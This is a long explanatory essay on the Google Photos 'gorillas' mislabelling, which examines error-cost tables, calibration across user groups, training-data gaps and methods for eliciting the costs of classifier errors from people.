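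Image recognition research also tends to count all errors equally. Campolo quotes the opening of the paper on the Toronto network that Google modelled its 2013 photo search on. The network's highest-scoring label was wrong for 37.5% of photos, and the right label was missing from its top five for 17.0%. Neither rate depends on which wrong labels the network gave. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, criticizes such measures for treating every label except the true one as equally wrong. It measures the severity of a mistake by how far the wrong label is from the true one in a tree of categories.

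However, averaging the severity of a classifier's mistakes is not a safe replacement, because a classifier can improve this average by making more small mistakes. Suppose one labels ten people as gorillas, at a cost of 1,000 each, and gets the breed of 1,000 dogs wrong, at a cost of 1 each. Its average mistake costs 10.9. If it gets the breed of another 9,000 dogs wrong, the average falls to 2.0, although it still labels ten people as gorillas. Karthik and colleagues noticed this problem, and found in their tests that some networks trained to make milder mistakes had mostly just made more minor errors, with about as many serious ones as before. Dividing the total cost by the number of photos, rather than by the number of mistakes, avoids the problem.

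### The training loss is not the cost table

The usual training loss, −ln *p*, which engineers call cross-entropy or log loss, contains no table of error costs, not even a uniform one. People who retell the Google Photos story often say that the classifier learned from a loss function in which all errors were equal, but this confuses the loss used in training with the cost applied when the software chooses a label.

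The loss encourages the network to give scores that match frequencies. Suppose that the network can't tell certain photos apart, that a share *q* of them show gorillas, and that it gives all of them the same score *s* for "gorilla" and 1 − *s* for "person". The average loss is

−*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

and this is lowest when *s* equals *q*. If 55% of the photos show gorillas, the best score is 0.55, however bad it would be to call the other 45% gorillas. The score is an estimate of what is in the photo. What to do about it is a separate decision, and the same 0.55 is useful to someone with equal costs and to someone with costs of 1,000 to 1.

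Flores and colleagues explain a more surprising connection, which goes back to research on forecasting in the 1960s. Let a wrong "gorilla" label cost *c* and a missed gorilla cost 1 − *c*, so that *c* = 0.5 means equal costs and *c* = 1,000/1,001 means 1,000 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is *c* itself. A photo that really does show a gorilla, with a score of *s*, will therefore miss out on the label whenever *c* is above *s*, and each miss costs 1 − *c*. Now add up these costs over every possible *c*, giving each a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is largest near 0 and 1:

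∫<sub>*s*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c* = ∫<sub>*s*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1/*c*) d*c* = −ln *s*

The result is the training loss for that photo. With two labels, log loss covers every possible ratio of costs and gives extra weight to the more unequal ones, so it does not assume that costs are equal.

With more than two labels, it is easier to see why people say the loss treats errors equally. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) opens with the statement that classifiers trained with cross-entropy "treat all misclassifications equally". This is a fair description of the loss on a single photo. The invented classifiers A and B had the same loss, although A gave its second-highest score to "dog" and B to "gorilla".

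Over many photos, the loss does differ between A and B. Suppose 60% of the photos that get these scores show people, 35% show dogs and 5% show gorillas. A's average loss is then 0.82 and B's is 1.41, because B's scores for dogs and gorillas are the wrong way round. Training would push B towards A's scores because B is wrong about how often gorillas appear, and it would push just as hard if the labels were "horse" and "donkey" instead of "dog" and "gorilla".

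The assumption that all errors are equally serious usually enters after training, when the software picks the highest score or uses one threshold for every label. It can also enter earlier, through the engineers' goal. Zhang and colleagues describe a low error rate as the most common aim in classification, and explain that engineers train with a substitute because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. A tiny change to one of the network's numbers usually leaves every label the same, so engineers can't use the error rate to tell which way to adjust it. If they then use accuracy to choose which trained network to release, they treat all errors as equal both before and after training, even though the training loss does not contain that assumption.

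The engineers could also build the costs into training. Elkan gives a formula for doing this by changing the mix of training examples. To make a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if it had costs of 1,000 to 1, the engineers would give each photo of a person 1,000 times its normal weight. But Elkan found that changing the mix has little effect on two common kinds of classifier, and recommended training on the examples as they are, then applying the costs to the probabilities.

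Karthik and colleagues later tried the same approach with a neural network, which was not one of Elkan's two kinds of classifier. They trained an ordinary network with cross-entropy and added a few lines of code that chose labels by expected cost. On two large collections of images, this brought the highest-ranked labels closer in the tree to the right answer, with very little loss of accuracy. Networks whose training loss included the tree had poorly calibrated scores, which makes them less suitable for later decisions about costs.

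Training still matters because an expected-cost rule relies on the network's scores, and no network gets every score right. But if a company already has a trained classifier and badly wants to avoid a few confusions, changing how the software chooses labels is an easier first step than retraining.

### Russell's use of the episode

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, presents the incident as an example of treating all errors as equally costly in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers on keeping AI under human control. On page 59 he distinguishes two roles for a classifier. In a "purely perceptual" role, it supplies probabilities, such as 70% for a Norfolk terrier and 30% for a Norwich terrier, and the rest of the system decides what to do. Russell thinks accuracy and good calibration are the right aims for this role. In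 a decision-making role, the classifier's output leads directly to an action, such as posting a label on someone's account. If the classifier can make mistakes, its designer then has to state the cost of mistaking each type of object for each other type.

Russell writes that this is how Google came to have its problem with gorillas. He says on page 60 that it is "unclear how exactly this error occurred", but calls it "almost certain" that Google's learning algorithm was designed to minimise a fixed loss function that "assigned equal cost to any error". With such a function, labelling a person as a gorilla counted the same as mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. Russell adds that this was clearly not the true loss function of Google or its users, as the public relations disaster showed.

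"Almost certain" is strong language for a system whose workings Google had not published, and Russell offers no evidence from inside the company. The phrase is reasonable for his claim that the loss function was fixed, because engineers normally train classifiers that way. His claim about equal costs is less exact. If Google trained with cross-entropy, its learning algorithm assigned no costs to particular errors, equal or otherwise. If the software then chose labels by the highest score or a single threshold, Russell would be right about the system as a whole. His own distinction between the two roles points to this reading, but he attributes the equal costs to the learning algorithm. Only evidence about Google's software could show whether it worked this way.

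Russell also argues that Google would have found it very difficult to write down the right costs in advance, since thousands of labels give millions of possible confusions, and he would prefer software that asks people about them. His count is right, since even the 1,100 categories in Google's 2013 photo search would need a table with 1,100 × 1,099 = 1,208,900 entries for wrong labels. But most of those entries could be 1 without anyone minding, and the worst ones would be in the single row for photos of people. Zunger's "words to be careful about in photos of people" would have been a start on that row.

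## Checking whether the costs were the cause

Russell inferred the equal costs from how engineers usually build classifiers, and everyone else who gives this explanation has had to do much the same. As far as is known, Google has never published the loss function it used to train the 2015 classifier or the rule the app used to choose labels.

Babak Hodjat, chief scientist at the start-up Sentient Technologies, gave an early version of this explanation soon after the incident, in *Google Mistakenly Tags Black People as ‘Gorillas,’ Showing Limits of Algorithms* (2015). He said that a machine learning system treated confusing two kinds of ape the same as confusing a person with a gorilla, although only the second mistake is offensive. He added that most systems made their best guess at a label even when they were unsure, which is close to the rule of picking the highest score. But Hodjat was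 describing the field from outside Google, and in the same interview he suggested that the system might not have seen enough gorillas.

According to *Image Classification*, Google's lesson for programmers, the company released photo search in 2013 and later incorporated it into Google Photos. This makes Rosenberg's account of the 2013 network somewhat better evidence about the 2015 app. But that account doesn't mention error costs, and Google could have replaced the network by then.

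It is therefore reasonable to guess that Google treated all errors as equally costly, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Even if it did, equal costs caused the "gorillas" album only if better costs would have kept Alciné's photos out of it. That depends on how the classifier scored those photos, and Google has not published the scores either.

### Too few photos, too few testers

Two former Google employees who worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had not put enough photos of Black people in its training data, and that it missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). The newspaper did not name them, and they were speaking eight years after the incident, but unlike Russell and Hodjat, they knew the system first-hand.

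Other evidence fits a shortage of photos. Vivienne Ming, another AI expert interviewed in 2015, said that some systems had difficulty recognising non-white people because their training images came from the internet and were overwhelmingly white. Google's 2013 network was trained on web images. In 2023 a Google spokesman said the company had since improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets", which suggests they had not been diverse enough. Hodjat's suggestion that there were too few gorilla photos is less likely. Rosenberg's team used 5,000 images for every category, so if "gorilla" was one of the categories and Google kept to that number, the network was trained on as many images of gorillas as of anything else.

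In an essay two years after the incident, Zunger wrote that the training data "included a wide range of people of all races and colors". That doesn't contradict the former employees, because a collection can include people of every race and still have too few photos of some groups. When the incident happened, he put part of the blame on the pictures being labelled. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes him on obscured faces and the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". If a camera has lost the detail of a dark face in a dim picture, more training photos of well-lit faces may not help much.

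Training data can also be wrong in ways that counting the photos of each group would not reveal. Metz writes that in 2017 Deborah Raji was working at Clarifai, a New York image-recognition start-up that was training a filter to detect pornography. The company used pictures from pornography sites and, as harmless examples, stock photos. The stock photos mostly showed white people and the pornography did not, so the filter was learning to identify Black people as pornographic. Adding more photos of Black people from the pornography sites would have made this worse.

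The labels on the training photos may have been racist. According to a profile by the Mozilla Foundation, the researcher Abeba Birhane would have responded to the Google error by searching the data for dehumanising labels and correcting them. Photos from the web come with whatever words people have put beside them, and some people deliberately put "gorilla" beside a Black person's face. A network trained on such pairs would learn to repeat the insult. Nothing suggests that this happened at Google, but nobody outside the company could rule it out.

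Poor testing can explain why Google released the classifier, but not why the classifier made the mistake. The usual measurements could miss the problem. Suppose Google had tested the label on 1,000 photos of gorillas and 1,000 photos of Black people, and the classifier had applied it to all the gorilla photos and ten of the photos of Black people. The label's precision would have been 1,000/1,010, or 99%, and it would have looked like one of the best in the app. But if users' libraries held one photo of a gorilla for every 1,000 photos of Black people, the label would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

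An employee who found her own family labelled "gorillas" would have recognized the problem without statistics. Finding the error depends on whose photos the testers bring, and a thousand extra testers with mostly white friends and relatives might have missed it. In AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Raji says companies still release racially biased products partly because their development teams are overwhelmingly white and male.

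Some years later, Google's Nest home-security camera, which used AI to tell whether a person on the property was familiar, mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the company rushed to fix the problem before customers could use the product. If this single unnamed source is right, testing can catch this kind of mistake, which supports what the former employees said about 2015. The case is less useful for deciding whether bad data or bad error costs caused the 2015 mistake, because Google could have repeated either fault in the camera.

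### The claim about dogs and seals

The claim that the same software also mislabelled white people goes back to Zunger, who wrote in a tweet dated 30 June 2015 that until recently it "was confusing white faces with dogs and seals". Rao reprinted the tweet on 8 July, so at least one outlet reported the claim, although people who think the press treated Google unfairly sometimes say that no journalist did. The Guardian quoted a broader version, in which the software had tagged people of all races as dogs "for similar reasons".

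Another of his tweets may have added to the confusion. According to PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015), he said that tagging white people as lemurs or babies as seals wouldn't have been a big deal. The comparison was hypothetical, but someone who half remembered it could easily retell it as a real event.

The claim is probably true in some form. Every version of it comes from one man, who was well placed to know but was apologising for his company at the time and had some reason to make the error look less racial. No screenshot of a white person under "seals" seems to have surfaced, but "until recently" could mean a version that the public never used.

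If so, a shortage of Black people in the training photos was not the whole problem, because the classifier generally had trouble telling people from animals. But Zunger gave no rates, so his tweets would be accurate even if the classifier made this mistake with one in 100,000 photos of white people and one in 100 photos of Black people. His "until recently" also implies that Google had already dealt with the error for white faces when Alciné found it in photos of himself and his friend. That fits the former employees' story rather well, since engineers mostly fix the mistakes they come across.

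### What a cost table can't repair

Suppose the classifier gives a photo of a Black man a score of 0.0005 for "person" and 0.9995 for "gorilla". With the invented costs of 1,000 for labelling a person a gorilla and 1 for the reverse mistake, the software chooses "person" only if the "person" score is above 1/1,001. This photo's score is lower, so it goes into the "gorillas" album despite the cost table. Keeping it out would require a cost ratio of more than 1,999 to 1. For a photo with a "person" score of one in a million, the ratio would have to be almost a million to one, and at that ratio most real gorillas would lose the label too.

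There is slight evidence that the real scores were this bad. Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015) reports that after Google's fix, the app no longer identified Alciné and his friend as gorillas but still did not identify them as humans. A tiny score for "person" would explain this, but so would the lack of a general album for people, and Google Photos did sort people separately, by face. If the scores were this bad, Zunger's plan for a list of words to be careful about in photos of people also has a weakness, because the list works only when the software has recognised that a photo shows people.

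Scores are likely to be least reliable for groups that rarely appear in the training photos. Suppose 2% of the training photos of people show Black people, and the network gives one in a thousand of these a "person" score of 0.0005. The loss on each such photo is large (−ln 0.0005 = 7.6), but together these mistakes add only 0.02 × 0.001 × 7.6, or about 0.00015, to the average loss over all the photos of people. Correcting them would barely lower the average loss that training minimizes, so the network may never learn to do so.

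A check of the scores can miss the fault for the same reason. Imagine that a company collects 100,000 photos that its classifier has scored 0.9995 for "gorilla" and 0.0005 for "person", has staff look at them, and sorts them by whose library they came from (the figures are invented):

| Libraries of | Photos with this score | Photos that show people | Share that show people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White users | 90,000 | 5 | 0.006% |
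| Black users | 10,000 | 45 | 0.45% |
| All users | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |

Overall, the calibration is perfect, since photos with a score of 0.0005 show people 0.05% of the time. But in the libraries of Black users, such photos show people nine times as often. The true expected cost of "gorilla" there is 0.0045 × 1,000 = 4.5, and that of "person" is just under 1, so the software chooses "gorilla" for those photos when it should choose "person".

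The comparison has to be between libraries rather than between photos of white people and photos of Black people. Every photo in those two groups shows a person, whatever its score, so there would be no variation in frequency to compare the scores with. A library also contains dogs, beaches and perhaps a gorilla. Whose library a photo is in is only a rough guide to who is pictured, since people also photograph friends of another race.

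Scores can also be wrong for everybody. Rosenberg's team used equal numbers of training images for each category, but real libraries hold far more photos of people than of gorillas. If "person" and "gorilla" were equally common in training, a score of 0.9995 means odds of 1,999 to 1 in favour of a gorilla. In libraries with one photo of a gorilla for every 10,000 photos of people, those odds become 1,999 to 10,000, a probability of only 17%. Software that made this correction would choose "person" even with equal costs. This calculation assumes that people and gorillas look the same in training photos and in users' photos, and Rosenberg warned that web images and personal photos differ. Still, ignoring how rare gorillas are could have been enough to produce the "gorillas" album, and it is not known whether Google's software allowed for this.

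### When the harm depends on who is pictured

A cost table with one row for "person" would be flawed even if the scores were perfect. In tweets that PetaPixel reprinted, Zunger called the error "ordinary machine learning trouble" that was "particularly bad" because of the history of racism. Many parents would laugh if their baby were labelled "seal". Labelling a person as an animal therefore has no single cost, and any one number in that cell has to be an average or a choice of whose case to use.

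Using one average cost for everyone works badly. Suppose that the label "gorilla" costs 1,000 on a photo of a Black person and 10 on a photo of anyone else, that the label "person" costs 1 on a photo of a gorilla, and that one in ten photos of people shows a Black person. The average cost of labelling a person "gorilla" is then 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109. If a photo of a Black woman scores 0.005 for "person" and 0.995 for "gorilla", the expected cost of the label "gorilla" is 0.005 × 109 = 0.545 and that of "person" is 0.995, so the software chooses "gorilla". With the cost of 1,000 that applies to her, the expected cost of "gorilla" rises to 5, and the software chooses "person". The average protects her less because the mistake has a lower cost for most other people.

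The remedy in principle is to let costs vary by example. The cost then depends on the particular photo *x* as well as on the true category and the label:

expected cost of label *L* for photo *x* = sum over all categories *t* of *p*(*t*) × *C*(*x*, *t*, *L*)

The arithmetic is no harder than before, but somebody has to specify which features of the photo change the cost. Using the worst-case cost for everyone would mean the software need not guess anyone's race. For "gorilla", this very cautious rule would leave few photos unlabelled, because few users have many photos of gorillas. It could leave many more unlabelled for "dog", the label that Apple's app put on William Damien's late grandmother, because people have a great many photos of dogs, often with a person's arm or knee in the picture.

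The penalty for an error can depend on other things that the software can observe more safely, such as where the label appears. The same wrong label does more harm as an album title over someone's face than as a doubtful result near the bottom of a search. Applying the high penalty only when a separate program has detected a face could fail the people it is meant to protect. Metz describes how Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT, could not get a face-detection system to find her until she put on a white mask.

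### The order in which to check

A reviewer with access to the classifier could tell most of these explanations apart. The reviewer should check the costs last, because the software multiplies them by the scores. If the scores are wrong, sensible costs will still produce bad labels, and people will be tempted to keep changing the costs to compensate.

A reviewer should first compare how often photos of people in each group get an animal label, and how often they fail to get "person". An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Metz reports that Buolamwini found commercial services misidentified the sex of lighter-skinned men about 1% of the time, but IBM's service was wrong for 35% of dark-skinned women and Microsoft's for about 21%. If one photo in ten showed a dark-skinned woman and the service was wrong for 1% of everyone else, IBM's overall error rate would be 4.4%,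 which sounds tolerable. Errors like the one in Google Photos are much rarer, so a reviewer should also compare the scores the system gives each label. If photos of Black people tend to get higher scores for "gorilla" than photos of white people do, that is a warning even when none has passed the threshold for applying the label.

If error rates differ widely between groups, the company needs to work on the training data, starting with a search for racist labels. A test set from the same source may contain the same labels, so staff need to check it by eye before trusting any error rate. The company may then need more photos of the people its classifier fails on, taken in the kinds of light in which they take pictures, and it should be careful how it gets them. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces for a phone feature, and the contractors it had hired reportedly targeted homeless people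 and students, according to The New York Times. If error rates are similar for every group, more photos of one group are unlikely to solve the problem, though the errors may still harm some groups far more than others.

The next step is to check calibration by group, using photos from consenting volunteers' libraries. The mix of photos has to match users' real libraries, because adding a few thousand zoo pictures to get more gorillas would change the frequencies. If the scores are overconfident in some libraries, the company can often correct them without retraining, by replacing each score with the frequency found in the check. If it doesn't know which group a library belongs to, it can use the more cautious correction for all of them. If photos of people score higher for "gorilla" than photos of gorillas do, the network needs retraining, because these corrections don't change the order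 of the scores.

It makes sense to blame the costs only when the scores have passed both checks. The reviewer can then use the mislabelled photos' existing scores to calculate how large the cost ratio would have to be to change the label. If 2 to 1 is enough, equal costs allowed the error, and a new decision rule will prevent it. If it takes a million to one, the reviewer should re-examine the scores. Google could have done this calculation for the concert photos in July 2015, since Zunger had asked Alciné for permission to look at his account, but it has never said what scores it found.

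## Finding out the costs by asking people

A company that has traced its bad labels to the costs it assigned to errors still needs better costs. Nobody can look up how much worse an insulting label is than the wrong breed of dog, so the company has to ask people, a process called cost elicitation.

Software with 1,000 labels can mistake each category for any of the 999 others, so a table of what each error costs has 999,000 entries. Someone who answered one question per entry, at ten seconds each, would need 347 eight-hour days to finish, and would probably stop thinking about the answers within the first few hours.

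### Asking fewer questions

Designers can avoid most of this work by sorting the labels into groups, such as people, pets, wild animals and vehicles, and assuming that mistaking one particular group for another always has the same cost, whichever labels are involved. With 1,000 labels in 20 groups, they would need 380 answers (20 × 19) for confusions between groups and 20 for confusions within them. The same respondent would finish all 400 in just over an hour.

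Asking about groups of labels hides all differences within each group. "Wild animals" would include both "seal" and "gorilla", so a single answer would have to cover both a harmless joke and a racist insult. The designers could put primates in a separate group, but only if they already knew that those labels were dangerous, and then they would have little need for a survey to find that out.

Another way to make the work easier is to ask "Which is worse, A or B?", since most people can answer that without thinking of a number. This doesn't always mean fewer questions, because putting 400 errors in order takes about 2,900 comparisons even with the best possible sorting method. The order alone also doesn't give the costs, because the worst error might be twice as bad as the next one or 10,000 times as bad.

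Designers can estimate how much worse one error is than another by asking people to compare one instance of the first with many of the second. They might ask whether it is worse to label one person "gorilla" or to get the breed of 1,000 dogs wrong. If the respondent says the first is worse, the next question uses about 30,000 dogs, and if not, about 30. If the true ratio is between 1 and 1,000,000, each answer halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After five answers, the highest possible ratio is only about 1.5 times the lowest.

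*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) turned this idea into a method for classifiers with two labels. The respondent sees how often each of two classifiers makes each kind of mistake and says which classifier is better. From the answers, the method works out how much weight the respondent gives each kind of mistake, and it provably needs only a small number of questions. If the search simply discards half of the remaining possibilities after each answer, one mistaken reply early on permanently rules out the correct weights. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), which uses the example of a doctor answering the questions, reports that its version of the search can tolerate some mistaken replies.

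This is harder to do with many labels. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) does it by giving each category one weight, based on how much it matters to get that category right. The weights could reflect that recognising people is important, but not that labelling a person "gorilla" is worse than labelling them "dog". The method also allows extra cost terms, and a designer could perhaps add one for how often people are labelled "gorilla", but only after thinking of that mistake.

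*CORTEX* (2025), a method for turning a classifier into readable rules, sets costs without asking people. Because setting them by hand becomes tricky as the number of categories grows, it calculates them from the number of examples in each category, so that the rules don't neglect rare ones. That aim is sensible, but a category's rarity has nothing to do with how harmful an error is. Gorillas are rarer than people in most people's photo libraries, so such a formula would probably assign a higher cost to missing a gorilla than to labelling a person as one.

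A better way to reduce the number of questions is to skip any whose answer would not change a label. For example, it doesn't matter whether confusing two terrier breeds costs 1 or 1.2 if the software would choose the same breed either way. But to pick the most informative question, the software needs some estimate of what the answer might be. If its designers have set all animal labels as equally harmless on a photo of a person, it will rate questions about gorillas as uninformative and skip them.

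### When the software is unsure of the cost

Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* that software should treat error costs as uncertain from the start. It would choose labels by considering a range of possible costs for each error, and would occasionally ask a designer questions such as whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal.

The proposal is one case of Russell's wider view that machines should be unsure what people want and learn it from them. Russell (2022) calls this an "assistance game" in *If We Succeed*. Only the person knows what they want, so the machine starts by assigning a probability to each thing the person might want, then revises these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

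Suppose the software thinks there is a 90% chance that labelling a person "gorilla" costs 1, and a 10% chance that it costs 10,000. The expected cost of the error is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.9

so the software should already be cautious, even though it thinks the error is probably trivial. If labelling a gorilla "person" is known to cost 1, the software will use "gorilla" only when the score for "person" is below about 0.1%. That is practically the same rule as if it had been certain that the insult cost 1,000.

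Russell argues that using this average is fine only when no more evidence is available. If the software can ask people, it may be able to make a better choice. Take a photo with a score of 0.005 for "person" and 0.995 for "gorilla". Without asking, the software chooses "person", at an expected cost of 0.995. If it asks and the answer is that the insult costs 1, it can switch to "gorilla", at an expected cost of 0.005. If the answer is 10,000, it keeps "person", at an expected cost of 0.995. Averaged over the two possible answers, its expected cost when it asks is therefore 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.995 = 0.104.

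| Score for "person" | Choice without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with asking | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | "Person" | 0.550 | 0.460 | 0.090 |
| 0.005 | "Person" | 0.995 | 0.104 | 0.891 |
| 0.00001 | "Gorilla" | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

The question is most useful for the photo in the middle row, which almost certainly shows a gorilla, but not certainly enough to risk the label. For the last photo, the software would choose "gorilla" whatever the answer, so asking wouldn't help. One answer also applies to every similar photo. If there are 1,000 photos like the middle one, a single question saves 891, the cost of failing to label 891 gorillas.

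All of this assumes that the respondent answers correctly. If the insult really costs 10,000 and a designer says 1, the software will label the middle photo "gorilla" at an expected cost of 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. Algebra shows that if designers miss a serious insult more than about 18% of the time, software that accepts their answers would do better not to ask.

Russell thinks software must allow for unreliable answers. In his example, a machine watches someone lose at chess. If it assumes that people always act sensibly, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. He also counts inaction as evidence of what people want, which is risky for photo labels. Most users who see a horse labelled "dog" will scroll past, and software that treated this as approval would infer that wrong labels do no harm.

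Uncertainty does not help much if the software assigns the same probabilities to every error. With 90% and 10% for each, every wrong label would have an expected cost of 1,000.9, and the software would go back to choosing the label with the highest score. (It could still leave the photo unlabelled, as the next section discusses.) Somebody has to set a higher starting probability that an error is terrible when the photo shows a person. Choosing these starting probabilities is most of the problem in this incident, and Russell lists it among the open problems.

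### What people have answered so far

A few early studies have put such questions to people, though none used personal photos. The study that came closest to producing a real cost table was about self-driving cars. For *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) ran an online survey from June 2019 to November 2020, and 520 people answered 5,045 questions. Each question showed a street scene with one object marked and asked how bad it would be if the car's software mistook the object for something else. The researchers had merged 19 categories into six groups, including "human" and "driveable", which left only 30 confusions to ask about. Respondents set sliders to one of seven values, from 1 (no worse than mistaking a car for a bus) to 1,000,000 (fatal).

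The software assigned each respondent at random to imagine being a passenger in the car or someone outside it. On average, those who imagined being outside put the cost of mistaking a person for driveable road at about 320,000, and those who imagined being passengers put it at about 55,000. The gap between women and men was larger, with women averaging about 450,000 and men about 40,000. The random assignment means the researchers can be fairly confident that point of view affected the answers. The gender gap is harder to interpret because the respondents were volunteers, and the men and women who took part may have differed in other ways.

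Chan and colleagues then used these costs to choose the labels from an existing neural network, and counted how many people it overlooked within the braking distance of a car travelling at 50 km/h:

| Costs used | People overlooked |
|---|---|
| Equal costs | 745 |
| Passengers' | 534 |
| Men's | 550 |
| Women's | 599 |
| People's outside the car | 607 |

Using any group's answers worked better than treating all errors as equal, but it also caused more false alarms. With the passengers' costs, the share of the area marked "human" that showed people fell from 88.2% to 85.0%. With the average of everyone's costs, a standard measure of how well the network outlined all kinds of object fell further, from 90.0% to 81.6%.

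Women and people outside the car rated overlooking a person as especially serious, but the table shows that, surprisingly, using their costs led to more overlooked people than using those of men and passengers. Chan and colleagues had noticed that the same respondents also gave higher costs to the opposite mistake, seeing a person where there was none. Only the relative sizes of the costs affect the label, so the two high costs partly cancelled out. Researchers could run into the same problem if they asked people only how bad it is to label a person a gorilla. They would also need to ask how bad it is to leave a gorilla unlabelled.

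The wording of the question matters too. In *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) give a dark-skinned person labelled as a primate as an example of an odious mistake. But they asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how reasonable different mistakes were. The workers looked at sample pictures from ten categories, such as dogs, ships and trucks, and rated each way of mistaking one category for another from 0 to 4. They got $2 each for about ten minutes' work.

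The method needed only 460 extra human labels by the authors' count, compared with 511,400 in an earlier project in which 2,571 people labelled 10,000 images one at a time. Each of the 460 seems to be a page of nine ratings, so 4,140 may be the fairer figure, but that is still less than a hundredth of 511,400. A network trained with the ratings was right 91.2% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary network (91.9%), while one trained on the image-by-image labels was right 83.6% of the time. To test whether the ratings had improved the network's mistakes, other workers judged 60 pictures from a harder collection, all of which every network had got badly wrong. The mistakes of the network trained with the ratings averaged 1.73 for reasonableness, and the ordinary network's averaged 0.74.

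Olmo and colleagues thought even this method would be too expensive for 100 categories, which form 4,950 pairs (or 9,900 if a mistake and its reverse can have different costs). They replaced the workers with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree by meaning. On a large image collection with 1,000 categories, this raised the rated reasonableness of some of the worst mistakes from 1.46 to 2.90 and reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

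But a person and a gorilla look alike, so a conscientious worker could call mislabelling one as the other quite reasonable, and WordNet records what words mean but not who has used them as insults. Olmo and colleagues recognise that a surprising mistake isn't always a harmful one. A self-driving car that mistakes a kangaroo for a boy will still stop, strange as the mistake is, but it may not stop if it mistakes the kangaroo for a bottle. They suggest asking people about the consequences in such cases, which Google would have needed to do.

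It would not be enough to ask users how well the software works. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people 30 sentences each, which a pretend classifier had sorted into descriptions of laptops and descriptions of jackets. There were five groups of 45 people. For three of the groups, the classifier made eight mistakes, so its true accuracy was 73%, but the researchers varied which sentences it got wrong:

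| Where the eight mistakes were | Accuracy that people estimated |
|---|---|
| Sentences that were easy to classify | 66% |
| Sentences that were difficult to classify | 73% |
| Sentences that could describe either product | 78% |

People evidently give more weight to mistakes they find obvious. But the study asked them how many sentences the classifier got right, not how much the errors bothered them. A Google Photos user in 2015 could have correctly said that nearly all the labels were right and still have deleted the app because of one mislabelled album.

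The participants also tended to defer to the classifier. When it was wrong about eight of the ten sentences that could describe either product, they still agreed with it 67% of the time. Designers should be wary of asking respondents to approve a suggested cost, because respondents might defer to the suggestion in the same way.

### Costs without a survey

Some newer work estimates costs from information that people have already supplied. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives them from disagreement among the people who label the data, on the idea that a mistake matters less on an example that divides the labellers than on one where they all agree. Classifiers for images, text and tables did better on this measure than on the ordinary error rate, so their mistakes must have fallen mostly on examples with low costs. Setting costs this way fits what Papenmeier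 and colleagues found about obvious mistakes, but it would not single out the gorilla label. Labellers would agree on what a clear photo of a horse showed as readily as they would agree that a clear photo of Alciné showed a person.

A language model could answer all 999,000 questions, but the evidence so far on the quality of its answers is not very encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared people's scores for different kinds of error with scores from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. People's scores for colour errors differed from their scores for the baseline kind of error by 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by only 2. For the baseline error, scores given with a picture differed from scores given with only text by 2 points for people and 32 points for GPT-4o. A company that relied on such scores could get a different cost table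 just by leaving out the pictures.

Language models can also have trouble using costs they are given. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on predicting diabetes, telling them whether a missed case or a false alarm was worse, and by how much. A model that used this information properly would diagnose diabetes more readily as missed cases became more costly, and less readily as false alarms did. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. The information about costs was present inside every model, but it did not reliably affect the decision.

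GPT-4o and the four models in the diabetes study are all from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Even the older models could be useful for the more modest job of going through the whole table and picking out pairs for people to look at. Language models learn from text that contains plenty about the history of comparing Black people to apes, so a model would very likely flag this pair. Checking a false alarm would take somebody only a few seconds.

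### Whether the questions would have caught the gorilla label

Google's 2013 photo search had about 1.2 million possible confusions. If Google had asked the designers about 400 of them chosen at random, the chance of including a person labelled "gorilla" would have been about 1 in 3,000. Asking about confusions that had turned up in testing would have been more sensible, but that might not have helped either if, as former Google employees said, too few people had tried the feature.

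Russell's own example would have worked better. Any designer would have said that mistaking a person for an animal was worse than mistaking a dog for a cat. Asking about groups has the great advantage that this answer covers gorillas even if nobody thinks of them. But the designers would also have had to say how much worse, and they might have based that number on earlier software that had labelled people as dogs. If they had said ten times worse, a photo with a score of 0.05 for "person" and 0.95 for "gorilla" would still have gone into the album, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 0.95.

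If someone had asked the designers about "gorilla" by name, they would probably have answered well. Zunger needed no explanation when he saw Alciné's screenshot, and he was soon discussing which words need care. But the designers' answers could have depended on whom they pictured. Someone who imagined a white colleague labelled "gorilla" might have thought the error merely silly. Showing respondents photos of several different people would be safer, as long as the people in the photos were volunteers who knew how they would be used.

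The designers could also have asked about every wrong label for photos of people, instead of choosing questions cleverly. Those labels fill only one row of the table, and in a system with 1,100 categories there are 1,099 of them. At five seconds each, a person could read through them in about an hour and a half and mark the ones that would be outrageous. Several readers with different backgrounds would catch more. It is hard to believe they would all have missed "gorilla", though they might have missed a word that is an insult only in another language.

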